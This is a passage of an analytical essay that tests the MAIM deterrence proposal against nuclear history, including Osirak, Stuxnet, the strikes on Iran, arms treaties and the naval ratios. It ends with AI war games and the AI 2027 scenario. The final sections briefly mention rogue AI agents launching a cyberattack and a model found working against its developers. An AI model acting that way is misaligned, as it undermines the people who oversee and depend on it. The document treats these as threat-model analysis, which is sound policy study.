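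Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Shortly before the Gulf War it tried to make one from the French reactor fuel and failed. The war and the United Nations inspections that followed ended the programme. Israel stayed far stronger than Iraq, at least as much because Saddam invaded Kuwait as because of the raid. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2004), a master's thesis, concludes that the strike gained time but was a one-time benefit, because later attackers would face dispersed and hardened targets.

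### What Stuxnet did to Iran's enrichment

The next large test was a covert attack on Iran. Malicious software called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for reactor fuel or bombs. Security researchers identified Stuxnet in 2010 and generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has formally acknowledged it.

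Estimates of Stuxnet's effect differ widely. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond, 2010) suggested that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The journalist David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the setback at 18 months to two years, while more sceptical experts pointed out that enrichment had steadily recovered. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Ivanka Barzashka, 2013) argued that Stuxnet might have temporarily slowed the plant's expansion, but that Iran's capacity kept growing.

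Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. If a ninth of a plant's machines stop for six months and the rest run normally, the plant loses about three weeks of production. An estimate of two years requires assuming that Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, which nobody can check.

By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before the Stuxnet attack. The number fell only after the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran agreed to cut it to about 6,000 and accept close inspection in return for sanctions relief. Stuxnet may have helped by giving diplomats time, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage will do for AI. But the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

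### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a twelve-day war. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Early estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months, in a leaked American military intelligence assessment, to nearly two years, from a Pentagon spokesman.

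In May 2026, a Reuters story published in the Miami Herald as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* reported the estimates that American intelligence agencies had settled on. Before the strikes, the agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to build a weapon. Afterwards, they thought it would need nine months to a year. The strikes added about six months, the same delay that Delaney's forecast for AI requires. The estimates count from when Iran decides to build a bomb, so the delay can last for years if Iran neither rebuilds nor makes that decision.

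A second and much longer campaign began on 28 February 2026. Two months later the agencies' estimate had not changed, partly because American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets. Some analysts said it was also because the attackers had few major nuclear targets left that they could easily and safely destroy.

Iran's stock of enriched uranium was the main thing the bombs had not reached. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent before the strikes, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported in September 2026 that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that Iran probably keeps the material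 too deep underground for American bombs to reach. American officials considered sending soldiers to retrieve it.

The attackers may have achieved more than these estimates suggest. Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and Albright thinks their deaths have made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. "Everyone agrees knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he told Reuters. The distinction would matter for AI too, since a laboratory can restore a stolen or deleted model from a copy but cannot replace an experienced research team that way.

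The threat of attack also shaped Iran's programme. Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said in November 2026 that Iran had built its underground sites because the United States and Israel threatened to attack, according to the Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Eslami has an interest in presenting the sites as defensive, but his explanation is plausible. Building underground is the kind of hardening that MAIM's supporters want states to renounce, and Iran began it well before anyone bombed its enrichment plants.

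### How the attacks affected inspection

Before the June 2025 strikes, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. By that November they had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA 2025), but Iran kept them away from the bombed ones. By November 2026, the only place they had recently been able to inspect was the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg story in the Business Times, reported that the agency could not verify the location of the highly enriched uranium or of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

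Iran says it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action, and strikes followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. A government in that position has reason to fear that an inspector's report will be used to choose targets, whatever the inspector intends.

Attacks on Iran ended much of the verification that already existed there. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to lead states towards verification. A threat can still have a different effect from an attack, since a state may admit inspectors to avoid being bombed but has less reason to admit them after it has been bombed. Inspection in Iran was also one-sided. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centres, each could lose its own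 access by expelling the other's inspectors.

The loss of inspections also leaves the attacker less informed. In November 2026, Stephen N R reported in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran had raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent. Without inspectors, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether Iran was bluffing or had decided to go ahead. Any decision about whether to attack again would have to rely on spying.

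### What the war cost the stronger side

Iran has no nuclear weapons and is far weaker than the United States, yet it has done serious harm. After a truce in April 2026, it severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) described falling American military stocks and falling political support at home. According to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026), American intelligence assessments in September suggested that Tehran believed it better understood its own strengths and the limits of American pressure.

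The damage also extended beyond the states at war. In June 2026, the IAEA (2026) reported that a drone strike had damaged an electrical installation and forced the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates to use backup diesel power.

For a time, it seemed the pressure might produce an agreement. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June, and the head of the IAEA said that Iran's pledge not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). By July, American intelligence analysts thought the two countries were stuck indefinitely between peace and war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). Nine months into the war, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that President Trump no longer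 wanted an agreement, that an American naval blockade continued, and that Iranian officials claimed to have plans to break it.

The United States and Israel remain much stronger than Iran, which has lost factories, commanders and scientists. In that sense the attacks preserved the existing inequality of power. But they have not settled the dispute, and the present situation looks like a precarious standoff. It is also much too early to know what Iran's programme will look like in 2035.

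### Why the United States did not attack China

The United States faced a similar choice over China in the early 1960s and decided to wait. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe this decision in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), using declassified American documents. President Kennedy considered a Chinese bomb a grave danger, and his officials examined options from covert sabotage to air strikes. In July 1963 Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would help to stop China or tolerate an American attack. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, showed no interest.

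Other officials questioned whether the danger justified an attack. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the military balance, because American forces were so much larger. He thought an attack would be very risky, both politically and militarily, and would set China back a few years at best. American intelligence agencies were also unsure they had found all the important sites. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack at that time. China tested one the following month.

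China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and by the early 1980s it had missiles that could reach the American mainland. The aggression that Kennedy feared did not follow, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes the political scientist John Mueller, who thinks the spread of nuclear weapons has had "remarkably limited" consequences. The United States kept a much larger arsenal than China for decades. China's share of world output eventually rose a great deal, mainly because of economic growth after 1978. The bomb helped to protect China's survival and made it harder to coerce, but it did little to raise its share of world output.

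This case weighs against the credibility of MAIM's threat. The United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority and China had no bomb, but American leaders still judged the risks too great. A state trailing in AI would face much greater risks in attacking a nuclear-armed leader. However, American officials held back partly because they came to believe they could tolerate a Chinese bomb. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its own independence might accept risks that President Johnson's advisers refused.

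### When states attack and how much delay they gain

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do so when they had already fought the target, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policies diverged. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter them. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they believe a particular country's bomb would be a major threat to them.

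Other researchers have reproduced the estimate for past violent conflict from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but not problems with the data. The data include states that considered an attack and rejected it, as the United States did with China, alongside states that dropped bombs. Most targets also had no nuclear weapons yet, so the finding about retaliation mainly concerns conventional retaliation. The United States or China could respond to an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons.

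The same two political scientists also examined whether attacks delay the target's programme, using 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime raids were less effective because attackers often missed or didn't know where the critical sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least justification.

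This is a problem for MAIM because, with a redline at intelligence recursion, states would wait until the rival is close to its goal, when the nuclear record suggests that an attack will achieve less. Abecassis prefers earlier limits on chips, which would let states attack when it is more effective, but a state that bombed a warehouse of chips would struggle to persuade others that it was acting in self-defence.

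Sixteen cases are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If 12 of them had caused a delay, for example, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent. Even that range assumes the cases are independent, but several of the raids hit the same countries.

Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that the results have been uneven because the attacked programmes were at different stages. A state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive, and foreign suppliers may refuse to help it again. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild more quickly, and its scientists and officials have invested their careers in the programme, so an attack may speed up its pursuit of a bomb. At stages in between, an attack can have either effect. She doubts that repeated strikes are a lasting solution, because containing the risk in the long term also takes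 political engagement.

Like the advanced state, a leading AI developer knows how to rebuild what it loses, but like the early-stage state, it depends on outside suppliers, because only a few companies can make its chips. Iran's reactor at Bushehr shows how much a supplier can matter. West German companies stopped work there after the 1979 revolution, Iraqi aircraft bombed the unfinished plant repeatedly in the 1980s, and the reactor began supplying electricity only in 2011, after Russia completed it. Attacks on chip production might similarly cause longer delays than attacks on data centres.

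### Leaders attacking trailing states

MAIM needs trailing states to attack a leader, but in most of these cases the attacker was ahead. Israel was the stronger military power when it bombed Osirak and destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. The United States and Israel were both far ahead of Iran. Weaker or roughly equal states have attacked too, but the clearest examples come from wars already under way, when the attacker had less reason to fear starting one. Norwegian resistance fighters, with Allied support, sabotaged a heavy-water plant that supplied the German nuclear programme in 1943. Iran bombed the Osirak site in 1980, at the start of its war with Iraq. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona, but they missed and Iraq gained nothing from the attack. This case is the closest match to MAIM because Israel was widely believed to have nuclear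 weapons.

The cases that historians can study are also a biased sample. If a government never began a nuclear programme because it feared an attack, deterrence succeeded completely, but there is no attack to count. Debs and Monteiro's model predicts this outcome when investment is visible and the threat is strong. The record may therefore make the threat of prevention look less effective than it is. Other omissions have the opposite effect. Attackers choose targets they expect to hit, so the attacks that happened probably went better than an average attack would have. Some covert sabotage has also presumably failed without becoming known outside the agencies involved.

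The pattern of strong states attacking weaker ones also suggests that a leading AI power could sabotage its rivals' projects to stop them from catching up, as nuclear powers have tried to stop others from getting the bomb. This use of sabotage tends to get little attention in the case for MAIM. The leading state would have better tools than its rivals and less to fear from their response. If states came to accept sabotage as a normal way to prevent dangerous AI, the leading state might therefore gain more than the trailing states that the practice was meant to protect.

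## Historical evidence on mutual vulnerability and shares of power

MAIM's supporters want rivals to be vulnerable to each other in AI. The best evidence of how mutual vulnerability affects states' relative power is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union spent about 25 years in mutual assured destruction. Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 did not involve the same condition, because Iraq could not destroy Israel in return. The naval treaties of the 1920s are a different kind of case, in which rivals agreed on exact shares of one form of power.

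### Secure retaliation and the treaty that protected it

A second strike deters an attacker only if the weapons that survive the first strike could do unacceptable damage, a condition known as secure retaliation. In 1961 the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that rivals should want each other to be capable of secure retaliation. As *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) explains, they feared a war in which each side attacked because it believed the other was about to. If both could absorb an attack and still retaliate, neither would gain much by striking first.

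Missile defence can undermine mutual vulnerability because it may protect a state that strikes first, even if it does little for a state that is attacked first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and 100 interceptors that never miss. If one side fires all its missiles, the other can intercept only 100, and 900 get through. But if those 900 destroy all but 100 of the victim's missiles, the attacker's interceptors can stop the whole retaliation.

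The two superpowers dealt with this problem in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Each gave up the right to defend its whole territory but could keep two sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. Each checked on the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty remained in force for a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States gave notice in December 2001, saying that it needed defences against smaller states, and left six months later. Russia objected but was too weak to prevent it. Fearon, in his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that the withdrawal appears to have contributed to Russia's work on weapons that missile defences cannot stop, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Long (2018) points out in *Red Glare* that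 Russia already had more than 1,500 deployed strategic warheads when Vladimir Putin unveiled several of these weapons in March 2018.

A promise to stay vulnerable can last for thirty years, but the stronger party may abandon it when it wants something the promise forbids. Russia could respond by building new weapons, but a state trailing in AI might find it much harder to rebuild its ability to sabotage a leader that had hardened its data centres.

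### Whether the superpowers accepted parity

Many political scientists expected rivalry to fade once both sides had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* calls this mainstream view the theory of the nuclear revolution and associates it with Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser. In this theory, neither side can win a nuclear war, so extra weapons bring no advantage and competition becomes pointless.

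The superpowers do not seem to have believed this. In *The Revolution that Failed*, the political scientist Brendan Green describes how the United States in the 1970s invested in missiles that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, periodically tried to defend its population, and planned for a long nuclear war. He thinks a decade of arms talks achieved little more than caps at very high numbers, with the possible exception of the ABM Treaty.

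Those caps also left room for competition. In 1972 the superpowers froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers on land and at sea but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fired everything could destroy only half of its rival's force. With three per missile, which the agreement allowed, it could attack every silo using 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve.

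The United States deployed missiles with multiple warheads on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971. The Soviet Union followed in 1974 and 1979, and struggled to make them accurate enough. By 1980, according to American estimates cited in *Negotiating Primacy*, the Soviet Union kept 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, which were easier to find and attack than submarines. The United States kept 24 per cent of its warheads on land-based missiles and half on submarines.

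The same article argues that the United States used the later Strategic Arms Reduction Talks to shift the balance further in its favour. Both governments said they wanted strategic stability but meant different things by it. Soviet negotiators wanted limits on advanced American weapons and missile defences, to preserve mutual vulnerability. American negotiators stressed the danger of heavy Soviet missiles. The 1991 treaty, START I, prioritised cuts to those missiles and left advanced American weapons relatively unconstrained.

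There are other explanations for the continued competition. In the *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's book, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues for giving more weight to organisations and bureaucracies. Air forces and navies want new weapons whether or not the weapons bring an advantage. *The Nuclear Seduction* argues that neither superpower had usable nuclear superiority after the Soviet Union acquired a basic arsenal in about 1960, and that leaders on both sides seem to have understood this.

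Both superpowers may have sought an advantage without finding one they could use. Neither attacked the other's homeland, as the theory predicts. But Green notes that the absence of a great war also fits explanations unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as the division of the world into two blocs.

The superpowers kept competing for relative strength despite their mutual vulnerability. Whether they were wise to do so matters less for MAIM than the fact that they did. States that agreed not to start an intelligence recursion would probably also look for advantages that the agreement did not cover.

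### What the Soviet Union kept and what it lost

The Soviet Union's secure ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons protected it from invasion, but not from economic decline or breakup. Communist governments across eastern Europe fell in 1989, and its military alliance, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved in July 1991. By the end of that year the Soviet Union had split into fifteen countries, although no foreign army had attacked it and it still had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads. Russia, the largest, kept about three quarters of the territory and half of the population. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the lands of the former Soviet Union produced about 9 per cent of world output in 1973 and about 3 per cent in 1998.

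Nuclear threats could not have stopped most of this. A government can threaten to destroy an invader, but such a threat makes no sense as a response to Polish voters rejecting the Communist Party or Soviet factories becoming less productive.

*Variable MADness* (2025), an essay by the nuclear analyst Austin Long, traces the decline to an economy poorly suited to the later Cold War. Soviet output grew quickly as long as the state could build new factories and mines and clear new farmland. By the mid-1960s this approach was producing less growth, and further growth depended on using resources more productively. The Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union had been spending 16 to 18 per cent of its output on defence since at least the late 1970s, probably at least twice the American share. The Russian historian Irina Bystrova puts the Soviet share at 25 per cent.

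Some of that burden came from wanting to match the United States. A commenter on Long's essay argues that the Soviet Union could easily have kept the ability to retaliate, but that its leaders also wanted parity, which was much harder to maintain. Long disagrees. He thinks Soviet leaders feared that American technology might take away even their ability to retaliate, and that this fear was acute by the early 1980s. If the commenter is right, ensuring survival cost much less than keeping an equal share of military power. If Long is right, a state that falls far enough behind economically may eventually risk its survival as well as its share of power.

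Military spending alone does not explain the collapse. If the Soviet Union had moved 8 per cent of its output from defence to investments that returned 10 per cent a year, its economy would have grown about 0.8 percentage points faster each year and been about 17 per cent larger after twenty years. That gain would have been too small to offset a fall in its share of world output from 9 per cent to 3.

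Secure retaliation may even have made the loss easier to accept. Green quotes the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who think nuclear weapons gave Soviet leaders a "margin of safety" that made retreat easier. He also quotes Monteiro, who argues that a world with one dominant power can last only because nuclear weapons guarantee the survival of other states. On this view, states that don't fear conquest have less reason to join forces against the strongest state, so their security can help it stay dominant.

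The Soviet Union is only one case, and an unusual one, since most great powers that lose ground do not break up. Britain, a milder example, tested a nuclear weapon in 1952, then lost most of its empire, and its share of world output roughly halved between 1950 and 1998. China's share rose greatly, though its arsenal was much smaller than the American one. Because nuclear-armed states fared so differently, having nuclear weapons is a poor guide to which states will prosper in a standoff, but these cases are fairly good evidence that a standoff does not keep their shares constant.

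### The naval ratios of 1922

Rivals have occasionally tried to set their shares of power directly. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which made the ratio among the three largest navies 5:5:3. The signatories scrapped existing ships, cancelled others and, with a few exceptions, agreed to build no new ones for ten years.

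Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender's. The American fleet would be only 43 per cent stronger than Japan's if Japan got 70 per cent, but 67 per cent stronger if it got 60. American codebreakers had read the Japanese government's messages to its delegates and knew that it would settle for 60. In return for Japan's acceptance of that figure, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, so their fleets would have had to fight Japan far from well-equipped bases.

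The arrangement held for more than a decade because it suited all three governments. They wanted to save money after the First World War, and battleships took years to build in shipyards that everyone could watch. It also favoured Japan, which could not have kept 60 per cent of American strength in an unrestricted race, because its economy in 1920 was about a sixth the size of the American one on Maddison's figures.

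Competition soon moved to other ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on the number of cruisers, so navies built many that fell just within those limits. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed Japan about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines.

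Many Japanese officers considered these terms humiliating. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, partly because he had accepted them. Hamaguchi died the following year. In 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, and the government became less willing to accept foreign limits. It demanded equality with the United States and Britain, failed to get it, and announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

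Japan's relative position then worsened. In 1940 the American Congress authorised the navy to grow by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from roughly 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. Japan attacked in December 1941. An American oil embargo also pushed it towards war, but the expected decline gave it a reason to fight early, as in Fearon's model of preventive war. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

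These treaties are the best historical evidence that an agreement can preserve a trailing state's share, since Japan got a far larger share than its economy could otherwise have supported. A similar agreement on AI chips could fail for similar reasons. Rivals would look for another way to compete, as they did with cruisers, perhaps through algorithms or robots, and the trailing state might reject a favourable ratio because it was not equal. Chips would also be harder to limit than battleships, because they are small and have peaceful uses that states want.

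### Whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that superintelligence could make nuclear weapons much less reliable at guaranteeing a state's survival. Fearon replies that to do that, AI would have to give its owner either a reliable way to destroy a rival's arsenal or a nearly perfect defence against it, and he doubts it can do either. Destroying an arsenal would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. As a very rough illustration, if the operation required 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, its chance of success would be about 37 per cent.

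Fearon argues that a threatened state could also put submarines in large lakes, smuggle small warheads into its rival's territory or place warheads in remote orbits. Some of these responses would themselves be dangerous, and he accepts that states might go through a costly and risky arms race to restore their ability to retaliate.

Fearon uses North Korea to illustrate how well nuclear weapons protect a weak state. It has a minuscule economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's, but is quite secure against invasion. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which states bid by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The state that cares more about the outcome may therefore win even if it is weaker. Nuclear weapons thus protect vital interests much better than minor ones, and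 Fearon allows that AI might still help a state seize marginal territory.

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) make a serious contrary argument that improving technology was already eroding secure retaliation, which is "neither automatic nor permanent". In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on that article, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would now have about a 90 per cent chance. The table applies these figures to 200 silos, assuming that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

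| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos expected to survive at 1985 accuracy | Silos expected to survive at 2017 accuracy | Chance that no silo survives at 2017 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 | Almost nil |
| 2 | 166 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 | 82% |

In 1985 such an attack would have been hopeless, but today a state that relied only on silos would be in real danger. Better sensors also make it harder to hide missiles on trucks or submarines. Lieber and Press still think the most powerful countries can protect their arsenals, but they expect weaker nuclear states to struggle, which would widen the gap between them. If they are right, the survival of a state that is being outgrown might come to depend on its share of power.

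In letters to *International Security*, Green, Long and colleagues (2017) disagree about whether the United States could track China's mobile missiles well enough to limit the damage from retaliation. Green and Long think this is more feasible than critics assume, because missile crews have to refuel, rest and communicate, and an authoritarian government may hesitate to let officers launch on their own authority. They accuse their opponents of a "fallacy of the last move", which means considering one side's countermeasure but ignoring the other side's reply to it.

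Glaser and Steve Fetter answer that China is rich and advanced enough to keep developing countermeasures. They imagine a launcher that can cross the Gobi Desert at 65 kilometres an hour. In the 30 minutes American warheads would take to arrive, it could reach any point in an area of about 3,300 square kilometres. Even if the United States knew every launcher's location at the moment it attacked, its entire ballistic missile force of almost 1,500 warheads could destroy only 8 to 20 of them. To do better, it would have to redirect warheads in flight, which would expose them to jamming.

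Superintelligence might solve problems that today's engineers cannot, so neither these calculations nor Fearon's list of countermeasures can settle the question. Fearon objects that a debate cannot guide policy if it assumes AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. His argument is most convincing when a state has time to adapt, and weaker if the leading state can develop and deploy several new weapons before its rival notices.

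### Acting on a false belief

Mueller's point about beliefs means that even an impossible disarming strike could cause a war. Suppose that a government values its survival at 100 and its present share of power at 20. If it does nothing about a rival's project, it will certainly lose its share, and it thinks there is also a probability *q* that it will not survive. If it sabotages the project, it keeps both unless a nuclear war follows, in which case it loses everything. It will accept any risk of war below

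(20 + 100*q*)/120.

A government that agrees with Fearon and sets *q* at zero would accept a risk of up to about 17 per cent. That limit rises to 25 per cent at *q* = 0.1 and to about 58 per cent at *q* = 0.5. The numbers are invented, but they show how a frightening forecast could make an attack much more likely even if AI's capabilities stayed the same.

The United States made a similar mistake in the 1970s, though it did not attack. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how the Soviet missile programme of that decade made the United States feel increasingly vulnerable, and how it responded with a massive build-up of its own. American officials feared that Soviet warheads could destroy their land-based missiles, and did not know how much trouble the Soviet Union was having with accuracy.

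Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military potential of AI if its rival feels insecure. He doubts this will be easy, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims and draw more attention than the government does. Fearon considers a deliberate nuclear first strike unlikely even if leaders come to believe it might work. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

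### What MAIM would add to nuclear deterrence

If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons already protect the United States, China and Russia from conquest, whoever builds superintelligence first. MAIM could then add at most a veto over a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a shared vulnerability in addition to nuclear deterrence, but they argue for it largely in terms of survival. A government whose survival was already secure might still want to prevent a sudden loss of its share of power, or fear that its rival would lose control of its AI. But it would have less reason to risk a nuclear war over the project, so its threat of sabotage would be less credible.

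If Fearon is wrong, a trailing nuclear power has more to gain from sabotage, and its threat to carry it out is more believable. But it would have to act early, because the nuclear arsenal that discourages the leading state from retaliating severely would be losing its value. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Most of the others could not sabotage a superpower's AI project either, so they would depend on allies under both forms of deterrence.

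Nuclear deterrence is also an imperfect model for how long a veto might last. A nuclear power can often restore its ability to retaliate by adding missiles, decoys or submarines, and only a few of its warheads need to survive an attack. A saboteur has to keep finding ways into projects that its rival is trying to protect, and may have to do so even after those projects need less computing power.

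The Cold War was also mainly a contest between two powers. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China's deployed arsenal to double from about 350 warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Parity is harder to define among three states than between two. If each state wanted as many weapons as the other two combined, no division could satisfy even two of them unless the third had none. An agreement on AI chips would face the same problem. The naval powers of 1922 avoided it partly because the Washington conference also ended Britain's alliance with Japan, which made the two less likely to fight on the same side.

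## War games and written scenarios of an AI standoff

No historical rivalry has involved machines that could take over AI research, so researchers also study invented rivalries that do, using war games and written scenarios. In a war game, people play governments or companies and respond to one another's moves. In a written scenario, the writers choose every move, though they may draw on war games. Both methods can reveal mistakes that people make under pressure and routes to war or settlement that an abstract argument would leave out. They can't show how likely those routes are, and a few hours of play can't show whether a division of power would last for decades.

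### When players attack the leader

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game in which teams, usually four, play rivals in an AI race, including the Chinese and American governments. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". MAIM depends on trailing states being willing to carry out this kind of threat. The developers also report that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the rivalry less stable. If real sabotage worked the same way, it would delay one state's dominance and raise the risk of war in the meantime, but do little to preserve the trailing state's share of power in the long run.

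But a player risks nothing by ordering an air strike. President Johnson's advisers, who would have had to live with the consequences, decided against an unprovoked attack on China in 1964. The choice of players can also tilt a game toward peace. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson expected escalation, but the crisis involved nuclear demonstrations and no war. Human players, or a different opening crisis, might have produced the war they expected.

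Few exercises are run often enough to estimate how frequently an outcome occurs. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises include one in which participants play senior American officials after rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. RAND summarised four runs of it. If nobody recommended a military strike in four runs of a hypothetical game, the true rate of such recommendations could still be as high as 53 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, even if the runs were independent. After 25 runs without such a recommendation, it could still be 11 per cent.

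RAND sensibly reported common issues instead of rates. One was that officials urgently needed to know who was behind the attack, because this would shape how other countries responded. MAIM would face the same problem if AI systems could act without their makers' permission. A government whose data centres failed might not know whether a rival state or a runaway AI was responsible, and might retaliate against an innocent state.

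### How *AI 2027* reaches its two endings

A written scenario doesn't let players choose what happens, as a war game does, but it can describe each step in much more detail. For *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote one ending, then a second that branches from the same events. They present both as predictions, not recommendations, and compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go.

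The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In February 2027, China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and the American president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent. But China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power into a single, heavily protected site, so the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Early in the story, then, hardening protects DeepCent from sabotage even though the attacker has better AI.

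In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's AI systems have made its algorithmic research 50 times faster than normal by September 2027. DeepCent is only two months behind, but two months at that pace equal about eight years of ordinary progress. China knows a good deal about the American project from its spies, and OpenBrain is running the kind of intelligence recursion that rivals would sabotage under MAIM. Chinese officials discuss stealing another model or acting against Taiwan, where a single company makes most of America's AI chips, and the Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres. Neither side carries out these plans. China asks for an arms control treaty, but the United States isn't interested.

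In effect, deterrence fails at this point because the trailing state doesn't act. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues don't dismiss the idea behind MAIM, and in their notes they refer readers to an argument that the dynamics of nuclear MAD also apply "to some extent" to advanced AI. But they had to choose what China would do, and they chose hesitation, where a player in Intelligence Rising might have chosen differently.

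The endings diverge when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

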